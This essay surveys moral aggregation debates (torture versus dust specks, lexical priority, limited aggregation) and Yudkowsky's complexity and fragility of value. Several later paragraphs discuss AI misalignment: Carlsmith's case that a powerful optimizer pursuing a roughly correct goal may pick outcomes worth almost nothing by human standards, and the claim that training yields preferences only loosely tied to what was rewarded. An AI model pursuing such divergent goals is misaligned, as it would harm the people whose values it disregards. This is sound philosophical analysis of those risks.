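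Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, challenges the link between consistency and expected utility. Many writers on AI safety have cited certain theorems as proof that an agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy when a better one is available. Thornley replies that none of these theorems states this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states only that an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

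One of these axioms is completeness, which requires a person to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a job in law and a job in music, and still have none if the law job comes with a $1,000 bonus. He might then swap law with the bonus for music, and music for law without the bonus, and lose $1,000. Thornley proposes that people never choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule would keep the music job after the first swap, and doing so goes against none of his preferences.

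Gustafsson also defends completeness with a money pump. The rule has the odd consequence that two people with the same tastes and options may have to choose differently because of what they once refused. Bentham's Bulldog finds it hard to believe that whether you should trade A for C depends on how you got A. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* gives less weight to the pump against incomplete preferences than to the one against circular preferences. But it argues that people with incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if they follow the plausible rule that you shouldn't disprefer an option that never does worse than another.

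Incomplete preferences would do little to help defenders of the specks, because they think the torture is worse, not that the two events are incomparable. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, makes this point about killing an innocent person to cure a vast number of headaches. If neither outcome is better and they aren't equal, then killing and not killing are either both permissible or both forbidden, depending on how one defines "permissible". But people who object to the killing think that killing is forbidden and not killing is permissible.

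### Sacred values and strict priority

Psychologists use the term "sacred values" for things, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for ordinary goods such as money. People become indignant at anyone who proposes such a trade, and sometimes want to punish them. *Feeling Moral* describes a government agency that rejected a report supporting a project because the researchers had calculated the project's cost per life saved. The agency then decided not to carry out the project. Yudkowsky compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same amount on mosquito nets, which would save about 200 children at $3,500 per life.

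People who say that no amount of money is worth a life still accept small risks of death to save money or trouble, as when they drive an extra mile to save $10 or don't call a doctor when they sneeze. Yudkowsky's explanation is that absolute rules serve a social purpose. Rules with exceptions invite abuse, and a government allowed to torture in special circumstances will soon claim that its circumstances qualify. People also seem more trustworthy when they refuse to put a price on a life, since naming one sounds like planning a betrayal.

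This is a plausible account of why people talk as they do, but it also gives them a reason to keep the rule. One reader suggested that a flat ban on trading other people's lives for money might have the best expected consequences, though he doubted it was practical. Another commenter, "Unknown", who argued for the torture, was fairly sure he would not torture someone for fifty years even to save New York, though he didn't think this made the torture worse than the deaths of everyone there.

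Yudkowsky denies that sacred values have lexical priority, meaning that any amount of a higher value outweighs every amount of a lower one. The name comes from dictionaries, where the second letter of a word affects its place only if the first letters match. In real decisions, the options would almost never be exactly equal on the higher value, so the lower one would never count in practice. The computer scientist Peter Norvig had noticed this about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm a human or let one come to harm. If that law had strict priority, some tiny difference in risk to humans would settle every choice, and the other two laws would never affect a robot's behaviour. Even thinking about a lower value would be wrong, since the thinker could spend the time on the higher one.

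The argument shows that lexical priority is unlivable, but not that it is incoherent. Somebody could rank gambles by the expected amount of torture and use dust specks only to break ties. Those preferences aren't circular. They violate only the axiom of continuity, which is close to Yudkowsky's claim that a small enough chance of a great harm is preferable to a certain small harm.

Bentham's Bulldog uses a case from the philosopher Michael Huemer to show how hard this is to accept. You can spare everyone on Earth a stubbed toe, or give one person a 1 in N chance of escaping torture, where N is far larger than 3^^^3. Sparing the toes seems much better. Now suppose the same choice arises in N galaxies. If what happens in one galaxy doesn't affect which option is better in another, sparing the toes is better everywhere, even though the alternative would prevent one torture on average. The argument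 also works against someone who rounds tiny probabilities down to zero, but it again depends on background independence.

### Doug's formula

There is a less extreme way to defend the specks, which is to say that small pains add up only to a limit. A commenter called Doug turned this into a formula:

badness = kI(1 − e^(−NT/a))

Here N is the number of people, T is how long the pain lasts and I is its intensity. The constant k sets the scale, and a controls how fast the total approaches its limit. Doug set k at 1, a at 100 person-years, and I at 0.001 for a speck and 1 for torture. The badness of specks never exceeds 0.001, however many people get them. Fifty years of torture has a badness of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 0.393.

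The formula avoids Norvig's problem because a small enough risk of torture can be better than the specks. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, for example, the expected badness of the torture is 0.0004.

Unknown pointed out that a pain of intensity 0.393 can't outweigh the torture no matter how many people suffer it, but a pain of intensity 0.394 can if enough people do. The two pains differ by the intensity of a single speck. Doug worked out that about 598 person-years of the slightly stronger pain would be worse than any amount of the weaker one. He found this somewhat undesirable but accepted it, and said the same was true of any two pains of different intensity.

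Unknown also objected that the formula treats a long pain for one person like a short pain for many. If solitary confinement has an intensity of 0.3, the formula implies that you should choose 3^^^3 years of it over fifty years of torture, which few people would do.

The formula also limits the total badness of torture, a worse consequence that neither of them mentioned. Torturing a million people for fifty years each comes to a badness of 1, only about two and a half times as bad as torturing one person. So a 39% chance of a million tortures would be better than one torture for certain. Doug could remove the limit for severe pains and keep it for mild ones, but he would then need a sharp line between the two.

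Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, replied that hard cases near a boundary don't refute a moral view, and that its defenders should have time to think about them. That would be fair if the only difficulty were finding the line. But Unknown objects to there being a line at all, because the pains on either side of it would differ by a barely noticeable amount.

### From torture to hangnails in small steps

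Norcross makes a similar argument without a formula. One death is less bad than some number of mutilations, which are less bad than a larger number of slightly lesser injuries, and so on through broken ankles and sprains to mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive, one death is better than some number of mild headaches. To block this conclusion by breaking the sequence, one must find an injury so bad that a single case is worse than any number of the next one down. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone who thinks about it seriously believes one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

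He adds that we already accept some deaths in exchange for many small benefits, as when a government raises a speed limit. The comparison is imperfect, since each driver gains convenience in return for a tiny risk to himself, while the torture victim gets nothing.

In 1996, Larry Temkin imagined a very long life that contains two years of excruciating torture, followed by a series of lives in which the pain becomes a little milder but lasts twice as long at each step. Each life seems worse than the one before. After 24 steps, the life contains a hangnail that lasts more than 32 million years. Temkin accepted each step but still thinks the last life is better than the first, so he gave up transitivity.

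Norcross distrusts that last judgement because nobody can imagine 32 million years. This is a good use of the evidence on scope insensitivity. He also notes that two years in 32 million is like 2.6 minutes in a life of eighty years. This is less convincing, because two years of torture contain the same pain however long the rest of the life is, and someone who believes in adding has particular reason to accept that.

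In a 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog applies the steps to people in scalding water. He says one person in water at 200 degrees is better than 100 people at 199.99, which is better than 10,000 people at 199.98. If he means Fahrenheit, 9,000 such steps lower the water to 110 degrees, a rather hot bath, and raise the number of people to 10^18,000, which is still far fewer than a googolplex. He objects that anyone who gives up transitivity must deny that something that gets better twice ends up better than it started.

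A commenter, Elif, replied that pain doesn't form a smooth scale. Elif proposed five levels, from background noise to "systemic collapse", and allowed adding within a level but not between levels. Elif argued that no number of radio waves can knock an electron loose, though a single gamma ray can. But physical thresholds are easy to find, and they don't show that what lies above one is infinitely worse than what lies below.

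Another commenter asked whether Elif would want people to die painlessly if they had more than a 1 in 1 trillion chance of suffering over a minute of excruciating pain. He estimated that road accidents alone give people in rich countries about 86,000 times that risk each year. Elif said yes, arguing that the dead miss nothing. This is an extreme form of the problem with Asimov's robots, because a tiny risk of the worst pain outweighs everything else in a person's life.

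T. M. Scanlon takes a position between adding up all harms and adding up none. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a man receiving painful electric shocks in a television station, where rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, but he allows that many serious injuries might count against one death. Alex Voorhoeve developed this view, known as limited aggregation, in 2014. In his version, we add up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. A lost leg may count against a death, but a headache doesn't, and a dust speck doesn't count against torture.

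This explains the steps without drawing a sharp line on a scale of pain. Each harm is close enough to its neighbours to count against them, but the harms at the two ends are too far apart. The drawback is that adding a third option can reverse the choice between two others, even when the third isn't taken. A case that Norcross devised to show the trouble with intransitivity illustrates this. A driver can send a runaway trolley down one of three tracks, where it will kill one person, break a million people's legs or give ten billion people mild headaches. Suppose that headaches count against broken legs but not against a death. If the only choice is between legs and headaches, the ten billion headaches are worse, so the driver should break the legs. If the track with the death is also available, the headaches no longer count, so he should cause them instead.

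## Complex values and simple arithmetic

The arguments about specks and torture concern how to combine many events, and they take the badness of each event as given. At the end of *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky says that the value of a single event may be very complicated. He thinks music means more than happiness alone, and he would rather have people compose it than machine learning algorithms that feel nothing, "so that someone should have the joy of composition". He is open to hearing that its value is more complicated than he realizes. But he wants no complications in multiplying by quantities and probabilities, and when lives are at stake, he writes, "I shut up and multiply."

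He supports this division by separating where to go from how to get there. You can find out that you were wrong about where a road leads by travelling it, but a wish to be in a certain place is harder to refute, though you may regret it when you arrive. He considers our intuitions about where to go "arguable enough" and our intuitions about how to get there "frankly messed up", citing research on framing and scope insensitivity.

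However, the two distinctions don't quite match. Whether a world with two specks is exactly twice as bad as a world with one is a question about where to go. Someone who distrusts intuitions about routes can still ask why mathematics should determine how bad a destination is.

### One event and many

We can write the division as a formula, though Yudkowsky does not. The value of an act is the sum, over all the events it might bring about, of

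p × n × v(e)

where p is the probability of the event e, n is the number of times it would happen, and v(e) is the value of one occurrence. The function v can be as complicated as you like, and the rest is multiplication and addition.

Suppose hearing a pleasant song has a value of 0.4, and writing one gives the same pleasure plus another 0.6 for having made it. A project with a 90% chance of getting 200 people to write a song each is worth 0.9 × 200 × 1 = 180. Playing a machine-made song to 400 people is worth 400 × 0.4 = 160, so the first project is better. If only pleasure counted, the first would be worth 0.9 × 200 × 0.4 = 72, and the second would be better. If we value a life at 10,000, a 2% chance of saving one is worth 200, which is more than either project.

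So the torture verdict doesn't require the premise about pleasure that Gowder attacked, because pleasure is only one of the things v can depend on. But the formula still adds value across people and puts songs and lives on one scale.

### Why the value of one event has no short formula

Writers on AI use the term "complexity of value" for the idea that v has no short description. Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, has an article on the idea, *Complexity of value*. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure. According to the article, nobody could encode this list in one page of Python code, though this can't be definitely established without first settling what morality is.

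In *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argues against reducing everything we value to happiness. He was responding to the futurist Greg Stock, who had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery, and that real science would be less fun. Yudkowsky says he would make sure never to take the pills. He wants the discovery to be real, and he wants somebody to enjoy it. He also cares whether people reach a good state through their own efforts or because someone manipulated them without their knowledge. He grants that most of what we choose makes us happier, but says this doesn't make happiness our only reason for choosing it. A writer who takes ibuprofen for a headache wants less pain, but may want even more to finish the blog post.

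Not everyone shares these preferences. Carlsmith reports that several of his friends would be content with a future where people have the best possible experiences inside machines, with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky's refusal of the pill shows that he values things besides happiness, and that most people probably do too, but it doesn't prove Carlsmith's friends wrong.

Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains how people came to have so many separate desires. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more copies of a gene. But no early animal could work out that eating fat in autumn would help it have offspring in summer, so evolution produced brains that found fat rewarding in itself. It did the same for sex, status, curiosity and helping relatives. Once brains could plan ahead, people planned how to get these rewards and later invented condoms and chocolate. Yudkowsky calls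 the result "a thousand shards of desire". He sees no reason to give up a taste for music just because evolution produced it.

*Fake Utility Functions* (2007) applies this to machines. Yudkowsky kept meeting people who proposed one simple goal that they said would make a superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human, turn out well. One such goal was "complexity", whose defenders said the machine would encourage mothers to love their children because the relationship is so complex. Yudkowsky replies that a machine seeking complexity would look for something more complex than a mother and child. The defenders had picked an example they already valued for other reasons.

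He also warns against leaving out even one value. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", robots protect people so thoroughly that nobody can do anything for themselves. Yudkowsky thinks a machine that wanted everything we want for ourselves except control over our own lives could produce a future worse than death. He says that trying to reduce human morality to a simple utility function is like trying to compress a large computer file to 10 bits. But a utility function can contain any number of terms, so he can believe in both expected utility and the complexity of value.

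A roughly correct goal does little damage when the person pursuing it has limited power. Carlsmith explains why more power might make it dangerous. Two goals can agree about the familiar cases people mostly choose between and disagree about extreme ones. A powerful machine searches many more possibilities for the one that scores highest on its own goal, and that one may be worth almost nothing by ours. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, since it leaves open when and why the goals stop agreeing.

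*Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the stronger claim that losing a single value could leave the future with almost no worth, though Yudkowsky says only some losses would be this serious. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind has all the right feelings but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so it can't enjoy them.

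If the value of a future were the sum of ten equally important features, losing one would reduce it by only a tenth. For one loss to destroy almost all the value, the features must combine more like factors in a product, where a single zero makes the whole product zero. So although Yudkowsky wants to add up lives, he can't think that the good features of a life or a civilization simply add up.

His 2011 paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* presented the thesis to researchers in artificial general intelligence. He argued that a safe superintelligence can be built, but not with a simple design. He thought a machine should learn and inherit human values in detail, and that those values should then be the starting point for further reflection. In 2008 he had similarly described human morality as a project of using intuitions to correct one another.

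Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a more recent version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They worry less about someone writing down a bad formula, because companies now train AI systems instead of specifying their goals. They argue that training produces preferences only loosely related to what the trainers rewarded, much as evolution produced people who like artificial sweeteners. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher MacAskill (2025) accepts that a near-ideal future is fragile, but he applies the idea to human mistakes as well. He too treats value as a product of factors, so that a future that gets halfway to the ideal on each of five factors achieves only 1/32 of the possible value, about 3%, even if people never lose control of their machines.

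### Boredom

Boredom is a problem for the formula n × v(e). If seeing a film once has a value of 10, the formula gives 1,000 for seeing it a hundred times, which nobody believes. Yudkowsky can't dismiss this as another failure to multiply, because *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He also thinks boredom is subtle. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom* summarizes the post as saying that we don't want to tire of breathing or thinking but do want to tire of playing the same level of a video game, and that changing the shade of the pixels shouldn't make it count as a new game.

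In September 2009, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why Yudkowsky treasured boredom but treated scope insensitivity as a mistake. People won't pay a hundred times as much to see a film a hundred times, or to save a hundred strangers. Dai doubted that the second pattern was an arithmetic error, since the brain has little trouble multiplying by eight in other contexts. He thought both patterns were more likely to be evolved adaptations. He proposed that any argument for valuing lives in proportion to their number, whatever we feel about them, must not work equally well for films. For example, the good feeling of saving a stranger isn't enough to show that strangers' lives are valuable, since watching a good film feels good too.

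I think the best answer is that the hundredth viewing of a film is worth less because the same person has already seen it ninety-nine times. That reason doesn't apply to the hundredth stranger, who has only one life to lose.

That stranger loses just as much when the rescuer has grown used to rescuing. This argument passes Dai's test, but only for people who value strangers' lives apart from their own feelings, and Dai pointed out that not everyone does. He expected that careful reflection would make most of us more empathetic, but not so much that we would value lives in strict proportion to their number.

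Yudkowsky had allowed for boredom in the sixth of his seven statements, where he called two harms exactly twice as bad as one only if they happen to different people and do not interact. Repeated viewings interact through the viewer's memory. One reader of the post likewise held that experiences add up across people but not within one person's life. On this view, v should apply to a whole life, boredom included, and only the values of different lives should be added.

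That works for the film but not for every kind of repetition. If a trillion people each have the same excellent experience once, none of them is bored and nothing connects them, so adding up their experiences gives a trillion times the value of one. Yet this outcome seems almost as dull as the future in *Value is Fragile*, where a single mind replays one experience forever. If variety *between* people matters, the value of one person's experience depends on what others experience, and background independence fails. Frankena's list raises a similar difficulty, because it includes a just distribution of goods and evils, which no single event can have.

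A defender of adding can answer that variety matters for good things but not for pain. A toothache hurts just as much if someone far away has an identical one. Statement 6 is only about harms, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But before applying the formula to good things, we have to divide the world into parts whose values don't depend on each other, and deciding where to divide it is itself a moral judgement.

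### Banana slugs

Z. M. Davis, a commenter on *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, thought adding up lives ran into trouble when the numbers were enormous. Davis agreed that in most realistic situations the same experience in two beings counts almost exactly twice as much as in one. But chimpanzees, dogs and fish surely count for something, so banana slugs might count a little too. If a slug counts as one hundred-thousandth of a person, a quadrillion slugs count as much as ten billion people. Simple addition would then favor a universe with 3^^^3 banana slugs and no other life over our own, which Davis called absurd.

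The commenter Unknown replied that a thing's value can depend on what else exists. One chapter of a book may be useless without the others, and printing the same chapter several times makes the book worse. A world with people can therefore be better than any world of slugs, but Unknown thought this was irrelevant to torture and dust specks.

The comparison with a book is sensible, but accepting it means giving up background independence for good things. Yudkowsky relied on that principle when he denied that other children's good fortune could make one child's less valuable. If lives are like chapters, an extra one might well be worth less because it repeats what the book already contains. Unknown can still say that harms add up, but then needs to explain why harms differ from good things.

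Yudkowsky could set the value of slugs at zero if they feel nothing, but the same problem would arise with mice or fish. He can't say that slugs have some value but that no number of them could outweigh humanity, because he rejects lexical priority. The problem is closely related to what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Someone who adds up the value of lives has to accept that claim or explain why adding applies to harms and rescues but not to creating new lives.

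This problem affects the dust speck case less than it seems to. A human brain has far fewer than 3^^^3 possible states, so nearly all the people with specks would have exact duplicates, and someone might doubt that duplicates count in full. But on the LessWrong estimate, about 8 × 10^15 specks are as bad as the torture, and that many people could all be different.

### When the journey matters

Another reader objected that Yudkowsky never explains why multiplication should override the value of the journey, or why it should do so only when lives are at stake. The rule seemed arbitrary to this reader, since logic doesn't change when someone is in danger.

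Yudkowsky has a reasonable answer, though he doesn't spell it out. He can multiply in both cases and count the journey as one of the things that have value. Suppose a volunteer's enjoyment of delivering medicine in person is worth 1, but staying at work and donating the wages would save one more life, worth 10,000. The enjoyment then makes almost no difference. With music, nothing that large outweighs the composer's experience, which is much of what makes the music valuable. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he recommends simple multiplication "at least if you care more about the destination than the journey".

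This explains why the volunteer's enjoyment shouldn't decide the matter, but not why a moral prohibition shouldn't. Yudkowsky writes that saving lives is more important than conforming to "any particular ritual in saving them". One commenter pointed out that this is itself a substantial moral rule, and that many religions reject it. A person who refuses to torture one man to spare others doesn't regard the refusal as a ritual, or as a feeling to weigh against the benefits. Yudkowsky could also include the wrongness of torturing in v, but sparing enough people would still outweigh it, and his opponent denies that any number could.

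### Limits on acting by calculation

Yudkowsky ends the post by calling himself a utilitarian, but only when his task is "overwhelmingly more important than my own feelings about it". He adds that it usually is, since few people are utilitarians and much remains to be done. If more people did the most important work, he could presumably consider his own feelings more often.

He placed a stricter limit on himself in the book's next chapter, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, first published on 14 October 2008. People who seize power often sincerely believe that they will use it for everyone's good, and then use it for themselves. Yudkowsky suggests that evolution favoured this pattern because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. He therefore thinks of himself as "running on hostile hardware", and treats his feeling that a forbidden act would benefit everyone as poor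 evidence that it would.

Yudkowsky applies this to the trolley problem, which stipulates that the killer is certain there is no other way to save the five. He replies that a human can't be certain of this, because human judgement about such things isn't trustworthy. He says that killing the one would be right for an artificial mind that power could not corrupt, but he doesn't apply that answer to himself. As a human, he tries to keep to the prohibitions that let people live in peace. For example, he doesn't rob banks to fund his altruistic projects.

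These rules rest on their consequences, so they don't contradict his arithmetic. He can believe that five deaths are worse than one and still think that someone who killed because of that belief would usually be mistaken about the facts. One commenter doubted that our unreliability would happen to justify exactly the limits society already imposes. The doubt is fair, since some accepted rules may be too strict and others too lax, but anyone who corrects them case by case has to use the same unreliable judgement.

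Yudkowsky kept his qualified claim to be a utilitarian when he edited the essay for his 2015 book. Years later, he advised people on Twitter to go three-quarters of the way from deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) to utilitarianism, and to stay there at least until they had become gods.
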